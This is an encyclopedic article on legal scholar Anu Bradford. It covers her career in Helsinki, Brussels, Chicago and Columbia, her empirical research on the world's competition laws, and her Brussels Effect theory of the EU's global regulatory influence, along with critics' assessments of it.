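# Anu Bradford: legal career, scholarship and public role

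## Legal training and practice in Helsinki, Brussels and at Harvard, 1997 to 2007

Anu Bradford is a Finnish-American legal scholar and a professor at Columbia Law School in New York. She coined the term "Brussels Effect" for the European Union's power to set rules for global markets on its own, without treaties or coercion. Before she became a professor, she studied in Helsinki and at Harvard and practiced law in Brussels for two years. Her main subject in those years was competition law.

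Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, is the law against cartels, abuse of market power and harmful mergers. In a cartel, rival firms agree on prices or share out customers instead of competing for them. A dominant firm abuses its power when, for example, it shuts smaller rivals out of the market. Many countries require companies to notify the authorities of a large merger and wait for clearance before completing it.

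The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposes EU laws and enforces competition law across the EU. It can fine companies and block mergers by its own decision, even when the companies are not European, though they can challenge its decisions in the EU courts. In July 2001 the Commission blocked the merger of two American corporations, General Electric and Honeywell, although the American authorities had approved it. Bradford was about to start at Harvard, and she used the case in her first article for an American law journal.

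### Helsinki, two parliaments and a Fulbright grant

Bradford comes from Tampere and studied law at the University of Helsinki. Before she had a degree, she assisted a member of Finland's parliament from January 1997 to January 1998, according to her June 2026 CV (*Anu Bradford*, Columbia Law School). She spent the first half of 2000 in Brussels as expert assistant to a member of the European Parliament, then advised the parliamentary group of the National Coalition Party, Finland's main centre-right party, on economic policy until December.

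Bradford received her Master of Laws, the first law degree students take in Finland, in April 2000, partway through her Brussels job. Her grade was *laudatur*, roughly summa cum laude, and her thesis won the Dittmar & Indrenius Prize for the best master's thesis in business law at the Helsinki law school that year. She received a Licentiate in Laws, a graduate degree, in March 2001.

In 1999, while still a student, Bradford published "Is There a Need for Multinational Competition Rules?" in the *Finnish Yearbook of International Law*. She was still working on that question in 2007.

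Bradford then went to Harvard for an LL.M., a one-year master's degree in law that in the United States mostly attracts lawyers trained abroad. An ASLA-Fulbright Graduate Grant funded her studies. She told Gairn (2021), in *Part of the International Conversation*, that the grant was her first goal, ahead of any particular university, because Finnish families do not usually save for American-scale tuition and she needed "the financial means to make it". The Fulbright programme also gave her a preparatory course at Georgetown University and help with the paperwork.

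She called the year "life-altering". She was struck by the Socratic method, in which the professor teaches by questioning the students, and by how confidently her classmates attacked established theories and kept arguing outside the classroom. She told Gairn that she decided at Harvard to become a legal academic. The setting may have influenced her account, since she was speaking to the Fulbright Finland Foundation's own magazine some twenty years later. After receiving her LL.M. in June 2002, however, she joined a law firm.

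### Technology licences at Cleary Gottlieb

From September 2002 to August 2004, Bradford was an associate in the Brussels office of Cleary Gottlieb Steen & Hamilton, an American firm with a large competition practice. She had qualified in Finland in 2000, and she joined the New York bar in May 2003. Gairn also mentions practice in Finland, but the CV does not list any. The clearest indication of what she worked on in Brussels comes from three articles she wrote with Maurits Dolmans, a competition lawyer at the firm, about the EU's technology transfer block exemption.

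A technology transfer agreement is essentially a licence that lets one company use another's patent, know-how or software to make goods (Eubelius, *New block exemption for technology transfer*, 2014). Most such licences do no harm, and many spread useful inventions, but two rivals could also license each other's patents and use the contract to fix prices or divide territories. The EU treaties prohibit agreements that restrict competition, except those whose benefits make up for the restriction.

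Arguing for that excuse contract by contract would be slow and uncertain, so the Commission issues block exemptions, which are regulations that clear every agreement in a given category that meets the stated conditions. Garcia-Delgado (2014) calls them self-assessment tools, since a company's lawyers can check a contract against the regulation to see whether it is exempt. The Commission usually adopts these regulations for a limited period so that it has to reconsider them.

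In October 2003 the Commission published a draft regulation to replace its block exemption for licences, and the draft worried Dolmans and Bradford. Its most important features were market share ceilings and lists of "hardcore restrictions". A licence would lose its automatic clearance above the ceilings, which the final regulation set at 20 percent combined for competitors and 30 percent each for non-competitors. Hardcore restrictions are clauses, such as price fixing, that deprive the entire agreement of its clearance, even if the rest is harmless. In the title of their article in the journal *World Competition*, the two lawyers asked whether Europe was "Really Better Off than with the Current Regulation".

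A year later they had changed their view. In *The New Technology Transfer Block Exemption* (2004), subtitled "A Welcome Reform, After All", they explained how the final text differed from the draft. Their main complaint had been that the hardcore list for competitors was too broad and could seriously hinder licensing between competitors, and the Commission had revised it. After comments from the public consultation, the Commission had also adjusted the list for non-competitors and its interpretation of "know-how", which determines the regulation's scope. It had rewritten parts of the accompanying guidelines, including those on competitors that license technology to each other.

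They still disliked the market-share ceilings. A licensing lawyer would have reason to, since market shares are hard to measure for a new technology and a licence can lose its clearance because the product sold well. On balance, though, they judged the new rules more liberal, more flexible and better grounded in economics.

This is a practitioner's verdict, and companies that license technology prefer a short list of forbidden clauses. The reform has still lasted. When the Commission renewed the regulation in 2014, it kept the general structure and most of the provisions of the 2004 text, according to Bausch (2014) in *New Block Exemption Rules for Technology-Transfer Agreements*. The next version took effect in May 2026, and WilmerHale's *Revised EU Technology Transfer Block Exemption Regulation and Guidelines* (2026) describes it as a recalibration that does not fundamentally reshape the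 law.

### Why there was no world competition law

While at the firm, Bradford also published a long academic article, *Assessing Theories of Global Governance* (2003), under the name Anu Piilola. In it she thanks her supervisor, Anne-Marie Slaughter, a scholar of international law who had argued that regulators and judges increasingly govern the world economy by dealing directly with their counterparts abroad. The article largely tests whether that idea holds for competition law.

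The problem is that companies operate across borders, while competition law is almost entirely national. By 2003 some eighty to a hundred countries had such laws, and more than half of them had adopted theirs within the previous decade. About sixty reviewed mergers, each with its own forms and waiting periods, so a country with a small stake could hold up a deal that twenty or thirty others had cleared. The laws also had different purposes. American law was mainly meant to promote efficient markets and consumer welfare, while EU law was also meant to promote fairness and join the EU's national markets into one. Since no rule decides whose law comes first, a company has to satisfy the most restrictive jurisdiction. Bradford took this last point from the competition scholar Eleanor Fox, and it is close to the mechanism Bradford later built into the Brussels Effect.

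The obvious remedy was a treaty negotiated through the World Trade Organization (WTO), the Geneva body in which governments negotiate and enforce trade rules. The EU wanted every WTO member to adopt a basic competition law and enforce it without discrimination. The United States opposed the proposal. Bradford acknowledged the advantages of using the WTO. It had a very broad membership and a working system for settling disputes, and it allowed governments to accept a loss in one field in return for a gain in another. Developing countries, for example, had little to gain from the stricter patents and copyrights in the WTO's intellectual property agreement, but accepted them in return for trade concessions.

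Bradford nevertheless concluded that a WTO competition agreement was, "at least for today", "neither possible nor desirable". She argued that trade negotiators seek openings for their exporters rather than protection for consumers, and that WTO rules restrain governments, not the firms that competition law covers. Competition law also has to change with economics, and a treaty is hard to amend. Only about half of the WTO's members had a competition law, so a treaty could have covered little beyond price fixing and market sharing.

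She preferred cooperation among the authorities themselves, with governments, businesses and consumer groups in supporting roles. Her best example was the EU and the United States, whose competition authorities had worked together on 689 cases between 1991 and 1999. That number counts contacts, so it is weak evidence of results, and the same authorities disagreed over the proposed merger of General Electric and Honeywell. Bradford also conceded that authorities generally could not exchange confidential business information without the companies' consent, which members of a cartel have no reason to give, and that rich countries could use such networks to press their rules on poor ones.

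The WTO talks on competition stalled at Cancún in 2003, and on 1 August 2004 the organisation formally dropped the subject from its negotiating round. Bradford left Cleary Gottlieb that month and returned to Harvard for an S.J.D., the school's research doctorate in law. According to Gairn, her dissertation was on EU and American competition law; the CV does not list its title. In these years she also taught EU competition law in Helsinki and international law at Brandeis University and Harvard College, and spent the summer of 2005 at the law firm Latham & Watkins in New York.

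In *International Antitrust Negotiations and the False Hope of the WTO* (2007), she returned to the failed talks, this time using game theory. She argued mainly against Andrew Guzman, who had proposed universal standards negotiated in the WTO in *Antitrust and International Regulatory Federalism* (2001). Guzman based his proposal on the theory that a country that imports more than it exports will enforce competition law too strictly, because foreign producers bear the cost, while a net exporter will be too lax, because the customers who overpay live abroad.

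Bradford read this as a prisoner's dilemma. As an invented example, suppose two countries each gain 3 points if both enforce their laws fairly, and 1 if both favour their own firms. If only one favours its own firms, it gains 4 and the other gains nothing. Each country therefore does better by favouring its own firms, whatever the other does, so both end up with 1. They need a treaty with an enforcer to reach 3.

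She accepted that states pursue their own interest, but doubted that national bias explained much of what competition authorities do. In her view, governments had been in one of two other situations. In the first, which she called "Deadlock", each country gets a payoff of 2 under its own law and 1 under a common one, because the burden of changing the law outweighs the benefit. Agreement would therefore leave every country worse off, and the talks should fail.

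The second situation is a coordination game. For example, separate laws might give each side a payoff of 1, while common rules on the European model give Europe 3 and America 2, and common rules on the American model do the reverse. Both sides prefer any agreement to none, and neither gains by breaking it afterwards, so it hardly needs a court to enforce it. They disagree over whose model to adopt. Normally the winner could compensate the loser, for instance with a tariff cut, and the WTO is good at arranging such exchanges. But with competition law, Bradford argued, nobody knew beforehand who the winner would be. The effects depend on future cases and are spread over many firms and consumers, so governments could not work out who owed whom, or how much. They also could not trust each other's estimates, because a government could gain by giving a false one. The WTO might have coped with either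 the unequal gains or the uncertainty, but it could not cope with both together.

This is a harder line than she took in 2003, when she still counted linking issues among the WTO's clear benefits. It also leaves the intellectual property agreement unexplained. She addressed that in *When the WTO Works, and How It Fails* (2010), where she pointed to the low net benefits of a competition agreement and the alternatives governments already had.

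More recently, Shen (2023) objected in *Rethinking Decentralized Antitrust Regimes* that the case for doing without common rules depends on a balance of benefits that will not last. More than a hundred jurisdictions now have competition laws, and developing countries are learning to use theirs against multinationals. The strictest authority sets the standard for everyone, so a lenient country can lose the benefit of a merger that its own officials would have allowed. In Bradford's terms, the payoffs are changing, and what was a Deadlock in 2003 may now be a game in which countries would gain from cooperating.

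That counts against the word "desirable" more than against her explanation of the failure. Her forecast that states would keep relying on informal cooperation has held up. *Transnational Competition Law Rules* (2025) still starts from the absence of a comprehensive regime and treats cooperation among authorities as the alternative. But the lack of a treaty is weak evidence for her two games in particular, because a prisoner's dilemma with failed bargaining would also have produced no treaty. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing whether authorities favour their own country's firms, which she later examined with data. Shen's remedies stop well short of a world competition code. One is a common clearinghouse for merger notifications. Bradford had suggested something similar in 2003, when she wanted the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly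 rich countries, to harmonise the forms and deadlines.

The 2007 article appeared in June, the month Harvard awarded her doctorate. Her Columbia Law School CV has no entry for the following year, and the next post it lists is an assistant professorship at the University of Chicago from July 2008.

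## Posts at Chicago and Columbia, and research on the world's competition laws

Bradford taught at the University of Chicago Law School for four years, until June 2012. The school is known for law and economics, which studies legal rules through the incentives they create, and some of her work there leaned toward this approach. With her colleague Omri Ben-Shahar, she proposed "reversible rewards" as a way to enforce international law. A government sets money aside and offers it to a state tempted to break a rule. The state gets the money if it complies; otherwise, the government must spend the same money on punishing it.

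Suppose breaking the rule is worth 10 to the state and the fund holds 6. Neither a reward of 6 nor a punishment of 6 would be enough on its own. Under the scheme, a state that breaks the rule forgoes the reward and also suffers the punishment, so it loses 12 if the punishment harms it by as much as the fund spends. The scheme works only if the government cannot take the money back.

The World Economic Forum named Bradford a Young Global Leader in 2010. She was a visiting assistant professor at Columbia Law School in the second half of 2011 and moved there permanently as a professor in July 2012. The school's *Four Distinguished Scholars to Join Faculty* (2012) described her as an expert in trade, competition and EU law and in international relations theory.

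Bradford has been the Henry L. Moses Professor of Law and International Organization since May 2014. This is an endowed chair, a professorship funded partly by a donor's gift and usually named after the donor or someone the donor wished to honor. Universities can use endowed chairs to keep or recruit professors. Columbia Law School's *Professorships*, written for potential donors, calls a named chair the highest distinction a university can give a faculty member. The Henry & Lucy Moses Fund established Bradford's chair in 1967. Henry Moses graduated from the law school in 1902 and co-founded the New York firm Moses & Singer.

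Earlier holders of the chair include Richard Gardner, who was also American ambassador to Italy and Spain, and the international lawyer Lori Damrosch. Damrosch's *Curriculum Vitae* (2020) lists her in the chair from 1999 to 2014, but also in a different Columbia chair from 2010.

Bradford has also been a docent in transnational European law at the University of Helsinki since September 2018. Finnish universities give this title to established scholars, who may teach there without joining the permanent staff. In spring 2022 she was the Henry L. Shattuck Visiting Professor at Harvard Law School. She has also taught for short periods in Haifa and at two universities in Tokyo. Since 2016 she has been a senior scholar at a Columbia Business School institute.

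In 2019 she was recognised on a list of forty notable women in their forties who work on competition law in the Americas. In 2026 she became a member of the Finnish Academy of Science and Letters, a learned society that covers all disciplines and elects its members for life. The academy gained 36 new members that year, according to its *Members* page. It allows no more than 333 members under 65, according to Turku Bioscience's *Laura Elo has been elected as a member of the Finnish Academy*.

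### The European Legal Studies Center

Bradford's main administrative role at Columbia is running the European Legal Studies Center, which teaches European law and promotes its study. George Bermann, a Columbia professor of EU law and international arbitration, founded the center. He also started the *Columbia Journal of European Law* with a group of students in 1994.

Biographies differ on Bradford's title at the European Legal Studies Center. Her CV lists her as director since July 2012, and Columbia's current faculty page calls her "the Director", but the center's own home page names her and Bermann as co-directors. News items from the time explain most of the discrepancy. Columbia Law School's *Columbia Journal of European Law Celebrates 20 Years of Outstanding International Scholarship* (2014) reported that April that she was co-director and due to become sole head the next year. By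 February 2015 the school was calling her the director. She was therefore co-director in her first years and is director now, and the center's home page is probably out of date. This matches Bradford's remarks at a dinner for Bermann in March 2026, when she thanked him for inviting her to co-direct the center and eventually take it over, according to Columbia Law School's *Professor George A. Bermann Honored at Columbia Arbitration Day 2026* (2026).

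She also took over his EU law course when she arrived in 2012 and still teaches it from his casebook. The center works with European universities, for example through a faculty exchange with the European University Institute in Florence. Students do all the work of publishing the journal, which comes out under the center's auspices, and Bermann and Bradford advise them. Bradford has also co-chaired the journal's executive editorial board since 2016. The center sponsors public events too. In April 2026, for example, Bradford led a discussion about Europe's future after a screening of the documentary *Why Europe Matters*.

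In January 2015, Bradford took twelve students on a ten-day trip to Brussels and Luxembourg for more than twenty sessions with EU officials, judges, company lawyers and her old firm, Cleary Gottlieb, which paid for the trip. They watched the EU's Court of Justice hear the case of a Frenchman who had lost his right to vote after a murder conviction. Each student wrote a memo on an unsettled question of EU law before the trip and a research paper afterwards. "I always want to make the EU more concrete", Bradford said in Columbia Law School's *Behind the Scenes at the EU* (2015).

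### Collecting the world's competition laws

In her 2007 article on global competition rules, Bradford had little systematic evidence for her arguments about how competition authorities behave, and almost nobody else had any. Most researchers who compared countries recorded only whether each had a competition law, and the more detailed studies covered a few years or a small group of countries.

Around 2012 she set out to fill the gap with Tim Büthe, a political scientist then at Duke University. She also wanted to test her own theory that when a government removes trade barriers, the companies it protected have more reason to form cartels or shut out rivals, so the authorities need stronger competition law to preserve the gains from trade. "I really wanted to elevate the level of conversation with hard, concrete information", she said in Columbia Law School's *Unveiling the World of Antitrust*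 (2014).

Two grants paid for much of the work. The U.S. National Science Foundation gave $216,000 for 2012 to 2015, and the Columbia Global Policy Initiative gave $288,639 for the next three years. Adam Chilton, a law professor at Chicago, became Bradford's main co-author.

The team looked for every competition law that each country had passed since its first one, along with competition provisions in other statutes. More than seventy Columbia students worked on the project over six years, many of them LL.M. students who could read laws in their own languages. They answered a standard set of questions about each law, such as whether it bans price fixing or allows prison sentences. Two students normally coded each law separately, and a third person checked the text where they disagreed. For five countries, language limits meant the team used one coder and a project leader instead.

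By 2018 they had coded 700 laws on more than 100 points. The laws came from 123 of the 126 countries that had a competition law by 2010, and from five regional organisations. Djibouti, the Faroe Islands and Iran were missing because the team could not find or read their laws. The main series runs from 1889, when Canada passed what is generally considered the first comprehensive competition statute, to 2010.

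Enforcement was harder to document. The team searched public records and wrote to competition authorities to ask about their resources and activities. When the Venezuelan authority refused to provide figures, a Venezuelan student read all of its cases and coded them herself. The researchers obtained at least some data from 112 authorities in 100 countries, but for most authorities the data covers only about 2000 to 2010. *Competition Law Gone Global*, by Bradford, Chilton and colleagues, describes both datasets, which are free for other scholars to use. Christopher Megaw, one of the co-authors, had led the student team that coded the laws.

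Bradford and Chilton tested her trade theory in "Trade Openness and Antitrust Law" (2019), with mixed results. Countries more open to trade tended to have stricter competition laws from 1950 to 2010, but the link disappeared in the early 1990s, when many countries adopted such laws. After 1990, more open countries still tended to have better-funded and more active enforcement.

### How the Competition Law Index scores a country

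In *Competition Law Around the World from 1889 to 2010*, Bradford and Chilton (2018) turned the coded laws into a single number for each country and year, called the Competition Law Index. The index is meant to measure how much legal risk a company faces under the text of the law. Prohibitions and penalties add points, while exemptions and defenses subtract them.

| Part of the law | Adds points | Takes points away | Maximum |
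|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Private lawsuits, fines, imprisonment, forced sale of assets, damages, reach over conduct abroad (1 each) | Exempt industries, exempt types of enterprise (0.5 each) | 6, doubled to 12 |
| Mergers | Compulsory notification, notification before closing, power to block on economic grounds, power to block on public interest grounds (1 each) | Efficiency, failing firm and public interest defenses (0.5 each) | 4 |
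| Abuse of market power | General ban (2), eight categories of abuse (0.25 each) | Efficiency and public interest defenses (0.5 each) | 4 |
| Agreements between companies | Four cartel practices, four restrictions between companies at different levels of supply (0.5 each) | Efficiency and public interest defenses (0.5 each) | 4 |

A hypothetical country whose law provides for fines, forced sales of assets and action against conduct abroad, but exempts farming, would get 2.5 points for authority, doubled to 5. It would get 3 more if the law requires companies to notify mergers before closing and allows mergers to be blocked on economic grounds. A general ban on abusing market power, along with bans on four specific abuses, would add another 3. Forbidding all four cartel practices but accepting an efficiency defense would add 1.5, for a total of 12.5 out of a possible 24. Bradford and Chilton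 then rescale the totals so that the strictest law in the data scores 1 and a country with no law scores 0.

Russia, for example, started at 0.68 when it adopted its law in 1990. Its score fell slightly in 1995, when it removed the right of private parties to sue, and rose again in 1996, when it added imprisonment. The two features have the same weight in the index, although managers would probably consider prison the more serious threat. Bradford and Chilton gave most provisions the same weight because they doubted that any ranking of importance would suit both America in 1900 and Kenya in 2010. They doubled the authority points because they thought a ban without penalties was unlikely to change what companies do.

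In 2010, the scores of countries with a competition law ranged from 0.14 for Benin to 0.95 for Japan and Saudi Arabia. The United States scored between 0.6 and 0.8. China scored 0.94 in 2008, when it introduced its general competition law. The average among countries with a law rose from 0.27 in 1890 to 0.50 in 1990 and 0.65 in 2010, and the number of such countries grew from 51 to 126 between 1990 and 2010. Countries have mostly added to their laws and seldom cut them back.

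Bradford and Chilton warn against reading these scores as a ranking of competition authorities. A country can have a severe statute and never enforce it. The EU scores surprisingly low because EU-level law has no criminal penalties and, in their coding, no private lawsuits or damages. Its reputation for strictness may come more from how often the Commission uses its powers. Member states also have their own competition laws, so a company in Germany faces more regulation than either the German or the EU score reflects. For that reason, a second version of the index combines EU and national law.

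The index also leaves out court decisions. To see how much this matters, Bradford and Chilton surveyed 166 experts from 86 countries. The experts described the courts' role in developing competition law as large or extensive in only fourteen jurisdictions. The omission is therefore less of a concern for most countries, but the United States is one of the fourteen, so the researchers coded its main cases separately for anyone who wants an adjusted American score.

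### Does the Commission favour European companies?

Guzman's theory, which Bradford disputed in 2007, implies that competition authorities will be tempted to be lenient with their own country's firms. American politicians and executives have often accused the European Commission of this, and their favourite example was its decision to block the merger of General Electric and Honeywell. One case cannot show whether they are right, because the Commission might have blocked the same deal between two European companies.

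Bradford examined the accusation with Jonathon Zytnick and Robert J. Jackson Jr., a former Columbia colleague, in "Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?" (2018). They used data on the more than 5,000 mergers reported to the Commission between 1990 and 2014 to test whether the Commission was more likely to challenge a deal when the buyer was foreign. They found no evidence that it had systematically used its power to protect European interests, and if anything, it was less likely to challenge foreign buyers.

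This is much better evidence than a handful of anecdotes, and it supports her view that national bias does not explain much of what competition authorities do. But it covers only one authority and one kind of case. The Commission clears the great majority of mergers, so an average over thousands of deals could hide political pressure in the few that governments care about most. Foreign companies may also have avoided deals they expected the Commission to block, and those deals would not appear in the data. The study also does not cover the years after 2014. Bradford evidently thought the question was still open, since she returned to it in a 2023 book chapter, "Can EU merger control resist the turn towards protectionism?".

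### Whose law did other countries copy?

Most countries that adopted a competition law after 1990 had foreign models to choose from. The United States and the EU both promoted their own approach abroad, and the American model was older and more famous. In "The Global Dominance of European Competition Law Over American Antitrust Law" (2019), Bradford, Chilton, Katerina Linos of the University of California, Berkeley, and Alexander Weaver used the coded statutes to compare other countries' laws with both models and found that they were clearly closer to the EU's.

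They attributed the spread of EU-style competition law both to EU pressure and to countries' own choices. The EU promoted its model mainly by writing competition clauses into its trade agreements. Countries also had reasons to choose the model freely, because it relies on an administrative authority applying fairly detailed written rules, which a government can copy without having American-style courts and lawyers. Bradford treats the result as evidence for the Brussels Effect, particularly the part in which foreign governments adopt EU-style laws.

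Comparing statutes will miss a country that borrowed ideas from American judges, because American competition law consists largely of court decisions that interpret short, old statutes. Bradford, Chilton and Filippo Lancieri partly addressed this problem in 2020, when they concluded that the Chicago School, the American movement that wanted competition law to focus on economic efficiency, had limited influence abroad. Similar statutes also do not show why a country chose a model. A country that hopes to join the EU, for example, has to bring its law into line with EU law whether or not it thinks the European version works better.

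### Do competition laws make countries richer?

Rich countries urged poorer ones to adopt competition laws largely because they expected open, competitive markets to speed up development. Earlier studies mostly agreed that the laws helped. In *The Limits and Promise of Global Antitrust Law*, Bradford, Chilton and Linos (2025) tested this with more detailed data on the laws and a method that better accounted for how each country's economy was already developing.

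The second change matters because governments do not adopt competition laws at random. A country might grow by 5 percent a year both before and after passing a competition law, while a neighbour without one grows by 2 percent. Someone who simply compared the two countries could wrongly attribute the faster growth to the law.

With these improvements, the average effect on economic development was little or nothing. But competition law was associated with faster growth in countries that had adopted it without a trade agreement requiring them to. Bradford and her co-authors take adoption without such a requirement as a sign of real domestic commitment, which they consider critical for the laws to have economic benefits.

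That interpretation is plausible, since a government that passed a law only to satisfy a trading partner has little reason to fund the authority that enforces it. But a trade agreement is an indirect measure of commitment. Countries that signed such agreements probably differed from the others in many ways, including bargaining power, and some may have wanted the law anyway. Governments that chose a competition law freely may also have been making other reforms that raised growth.

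The finding also complicates the 2019 result. Trade agreements were one of the main ways the EU spread its competition law, and the 2025 article suggests that laws adopted under such agreements did less for the countries that adopted them. An American Society of International Law interest group that promotes social science research named the article the best of 2025.

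## The Brussels Effect: the 2012 article and the 2020 book

In 2007 Bradford had explained why governments would not agree on a world competition law. Yet companies in many industries were following similar rules in most of the countries where they did business, without a treaty requiring it. Bradford argued that these were the EU's rules, and that under certain conditions a government with a large market can set standards for the whole world simply by regulating at home.

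The idea first appears in Bradford's CV in April 2009, when she presented a paper titled "The Brussels Effect" at a faculty workshop at Chicago, nine months after she began teaching there. She presented it in Florence and at Duke and Columbia in autumn 2011, and published *The Brussels Effect* in the *Northwestern University Law Review* in December 2012. Bradford called the EU's global power "unprecedented and deeply underestimated" during the euro crisis, when much of the commentary on the EU was about its decline. She restated the argument for a law and economics journal in *Exporting Standards* (2014). Oxford University Press published her book, *The Brussels Effect: How the European Union Rules the World*, in early 2020.

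### The debt to California

Bradford adapted the name from the "California effect", which the political scientist David Vogel described in 1995. California has many consumers and strict consumer and environmental rules, so companies often find it cheaper to make everything to Californian standards than to make a second version for other states. This ran counter to a common fear that free trade would start a "race to the bottom", in which countries loosen their rules to attract business.

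Bradford extended the idea from one country to the world economy and tried to specify when it works. Earlier writers had mostly explained it by market size and the savings from mass production, and most of their examples were environmental. She also pointed out that California cannot make rules that conflict with federal law unless Washington grants a waiver, whereas no government has that kind of power over the EU.

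### Five conditions

Bradford treats her conditions as cumulative, so the effect should fail if any one of them is missing.

Bradford starts with market size. In 2014 she put the EU at 500 million consumers and an economy of about $17 trillion, compared with $15 trillion for the United States and $8 trillion for China. The effect on a particular company depends on how much it sells in Europe compared with what it could sell at home or elsewhere. EU rules on recyclable parts and toxic metals in cars had little effect on American carmakers, which sold almost no cars there, but Japanese and Korean carmakers sold many and had to adjust.

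A large market is of little use to a government that cannot write and enforce detailed rules. Bradford calls this ability regulatory capacity. It requires expert staff and the power to punish companies or shut them out of the market. She thought the fast-growing Asian economies would need time to build it. The EU also lacks it in corporate tax and much of energy policy, because its member states have kept control of those fields.

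The government must also want strict rules. Until the 1980s the United States often set the world's consumer and environmental standards, and European companies adjusted to them. Since then the EU has usually been stricter, partly because it follows the precautionary principle, which lets regulators act on reasonable grounds for concern before anyone can quantify the risk. Bradford adds that the Commission has strong reasons to regulate. The EU's budget is only about 1 percent of its economic output, so the Commission cannot gain influence through spending, but it can issue regulations because companies and national governments pay most of the cost. Strictness matters because a company that meets the toughest rule usually meets the looser ones too. The United States therefore cannot displace an EU standard by offering a more lenient one.

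The rule must also apply to what Bradford calls inelastic targets, meaning people or things that cannot move to escape it. European shoppers stay in Europe, so a toymaker has to follow EU rules to reach them, wherever its factory is. Capital moves more easily, so if the EU taxed financial transactions heavily, traders could take their business to another financial centre. This is one reason Bradford expected American financial rules to spread less than European consumer rules.

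The conditions so far explain only why a foreign company obeys EU law in Europe. Whether it also follows EU law elsewhere depends on non-divisibility, meaning that keeping separate versions for different markets is impossible or more expensive than keeping one. In *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021), an interview with the *Revue Européenne du Droit*, Bradford said this condition "does the most analytical work in the theory".

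A hypothetical paint company earns $10 million a year in Europe and would have to spend $4 million a year to meet a new EU rule, so it complies there. Using the EU formula everywhere else would add $2 million in ingredients, while keeping a separate production line for the old paint would cost $3 million. The company therefore sells the EU version worldwide, although no other government asked it to. If the extra ingredients cost $5 million instead, it would keep both lines, and the rule would affect only the paint it sells in the EU.

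Sometimes the law rules out separate versions. When the Commission blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell, it ended the deal everywhere, because two companies cannot merge in America and remain separate in Europe. In other cases the obstacle is technical. Bradford wrote that Google adjusted its global operations to EU privacy rules because it had difficulty isolating its European data. She added that such obstacles might not last, since a company that dislikes a rule has a reason to develop technology to split its product. In the 2021 interview, she said that reputation also matters, because some companies could easily offer weaker protection outside Europe but do not want their customers there to notice the difference.

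### Chemicals pass the test and car emissions fail it

In her book, Bradford identifies chemicals as one of the fields where the effect is strongest. The EU adopted its main chemicals regulation, REACH, in 2006, and it covers about 30,000 chemicals. It requires companies to register the substances they sell in the EU and provide safety data.

All five conditions hold for REACH. Europe is too large a market for most chemical producers to abandon. The EU has the regulatory capacity, including a specialised agency in Helsinki that manages the registrations. The rules were stricter than American ones, and they apply to products sold to European buyers, so producers cannot avoid them by moving a factory. Many producers would also find it too expensive to develop different products for different markets. Relying on Vogel, Bradford reports that Dow Chemical announced that all its production would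 comply with REACH. Revlon, Unilever and L'Oréal reformulated all their products, and Estée Lauder used a single safety standard for 95 percent of its production.

The example covers only a few large companies, and their announcements are weaker evidence than an inspection of what they sell. The example is still useful because the American chemicals industry had persuaded its government to campaign against REACH, so the industry is unlikely to have adopted the same rules unprompted.

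Bradford notes that carmakers respond to different national and regional emission standards with different technologies. Because the product is divisible, companies have no reason to apply the EU's limits worldwide, even though Europe is a large market for many foreign carmakers, the EU can enforce its limits, and European drivers are not going to move abroad to buy a car. India nevertheless modelled its own limits on the EU's, so EU rules can spread through governments even where companies do not apply them worldwide.

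### From companies to governments

Bradford calls companies' choice to follow EU rules worldwide the de facto Brussels Effect. The de jure Brussels Effect occurs when other governments adopt EU-style laws. In her articles, she connected the two mainly through lobbying. An American exporter that has paid to meet an EU standard competes at home with smaller firms that do not export and can still use the cheaper method. The exporter can remove that disadvantage by persuading its government to adopt the EU rule, but the smaller firms will oppose the law.

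By 2021 Bradford was describing a broader set of ways EU rules spread. For example, the rules are available in many languages, and the EU offers technical help to governments that want to adopt them. The rules are also detailed and easy to copy, as she and her co-authors had argued about competition law in 2019.

In the articles, however, Bradford considered the de facto effect more common. Foreign governments often keep their own laws while their largest companies follow the EU's. This also solves the coordination problem she had described in 2007, because companies settle on the strictest rule and nobody has to negotiate over whose to adopt.

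The theory also predicts that the EU will still want a treaty setting international standards for products that European companies mostly export, because their foreign competitors may sell little in Europe and have no reason to follow EU rules. The EU should rely on the market for products it mostly imports.

Critics described the EU's regulatory influence abroad as imperialism. *The Wall Street Journal* headlined a 2007 piece "Regulatory Imperialism", and the trade lawyer Lawrence Kogan accused the EU of "environmental cultural imperialism". Bradford replied that the EU wrote most of these rules to build its own single market, and that their influence abroad was largely a by-product. She qualified this in 2021, saying that the Commission had learned to use the effect, for example to reassure European companies that their foreign competitors would face the same costs.

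She also rejects the charge that the EU regulates to protect European companies. She said in the interview that the winners in its competition cases against American technology firms are mostly other American firms, including the complainants. In the General Electric case, too, the main complainant was an American company, United Technologies, which had lost its own bid for Honeywell.

### What the book added

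The book keeps the five conditions and tests them in four fields: competition, the digital economy, consumer health and safety, and the environment. The environmental chapter, for instance, covers the EU's limits on hazardous substances in electronics, its ban on cosmetics tested on animals and its market in emission permits. Bradford then asks whether the effect is good for the world and whether it will last, and her answers are generally positive.

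Brexit was an obvious test of Bradford's theory. Britain left the EU on 31 January 2020, just as the book came out, and many Brexit supporters had promised freedom from EU rules. Bradford had been arguing since the day of the 2016 referendum that Britain would not escape them. She reasoned that the EU would remain Britain's largest export market, so British companies would still follow its rules, but Britain would no longer have a vote on them.

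Maria Patrin, a scholar of EU law, found the argument convincing but not very new. In *Anu Bradford, The Brussels Effect* (2021), a review for the *European Journal of Legal Studies*, she wrote that Bradford had already developed the core of the argument in 2012 and that the book "adds little to the basic theory". She thought it did add more evidence and an assessment of later events. Patrin had seen the effect herself as a consultant in Brussels, when she would fly to Japan to brief manufacturers on new EU legislation, and they used the information to plan production.

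Reviewers outside the law journals were more enthusiastic. The political scientist Andrew Moravcsik wrote in *Foreign Affairs* that the book might well be "the single most important book on Europe's global influence" in a decade. In the *Financial Times*, Alan Beattie called it impressive and predicted that it would be "the definitive reference guide", according to the extract on Abbey's page for *The Brussels Effect*. *Foreign Affairs* named it one of the best books of 2020 and, in 2022, included it in a list of essential books about the past century and the one ahead. The book has also been published in Italian, Japanese, Chinese and Korean.

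### Would it have happened anyway?

When a company adopts an EU rule worldwide, it may have been planning the change already. In 2022, the EU required new phones to use the USB-C charging port by the end of 2024. Apple switched the iPhone in 2023 and sold the new version everywhere, which is consistent with the Brussels Effect. But Apple had already put USB-C on its laptops and some of its iPads, so it is unclear whether the EU forced the change or only brought it forward.

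Bradford's theory makes this problem harder. By her definition, companies follow the EU rule reluctantly, because obeying costs less than leaving the EU market. A researcher therefore needs to know what a company would have preferred without the rule, and companies seldom publish that. The best substitute is evidence that companies openly opposed the rule, as they did with REACH.

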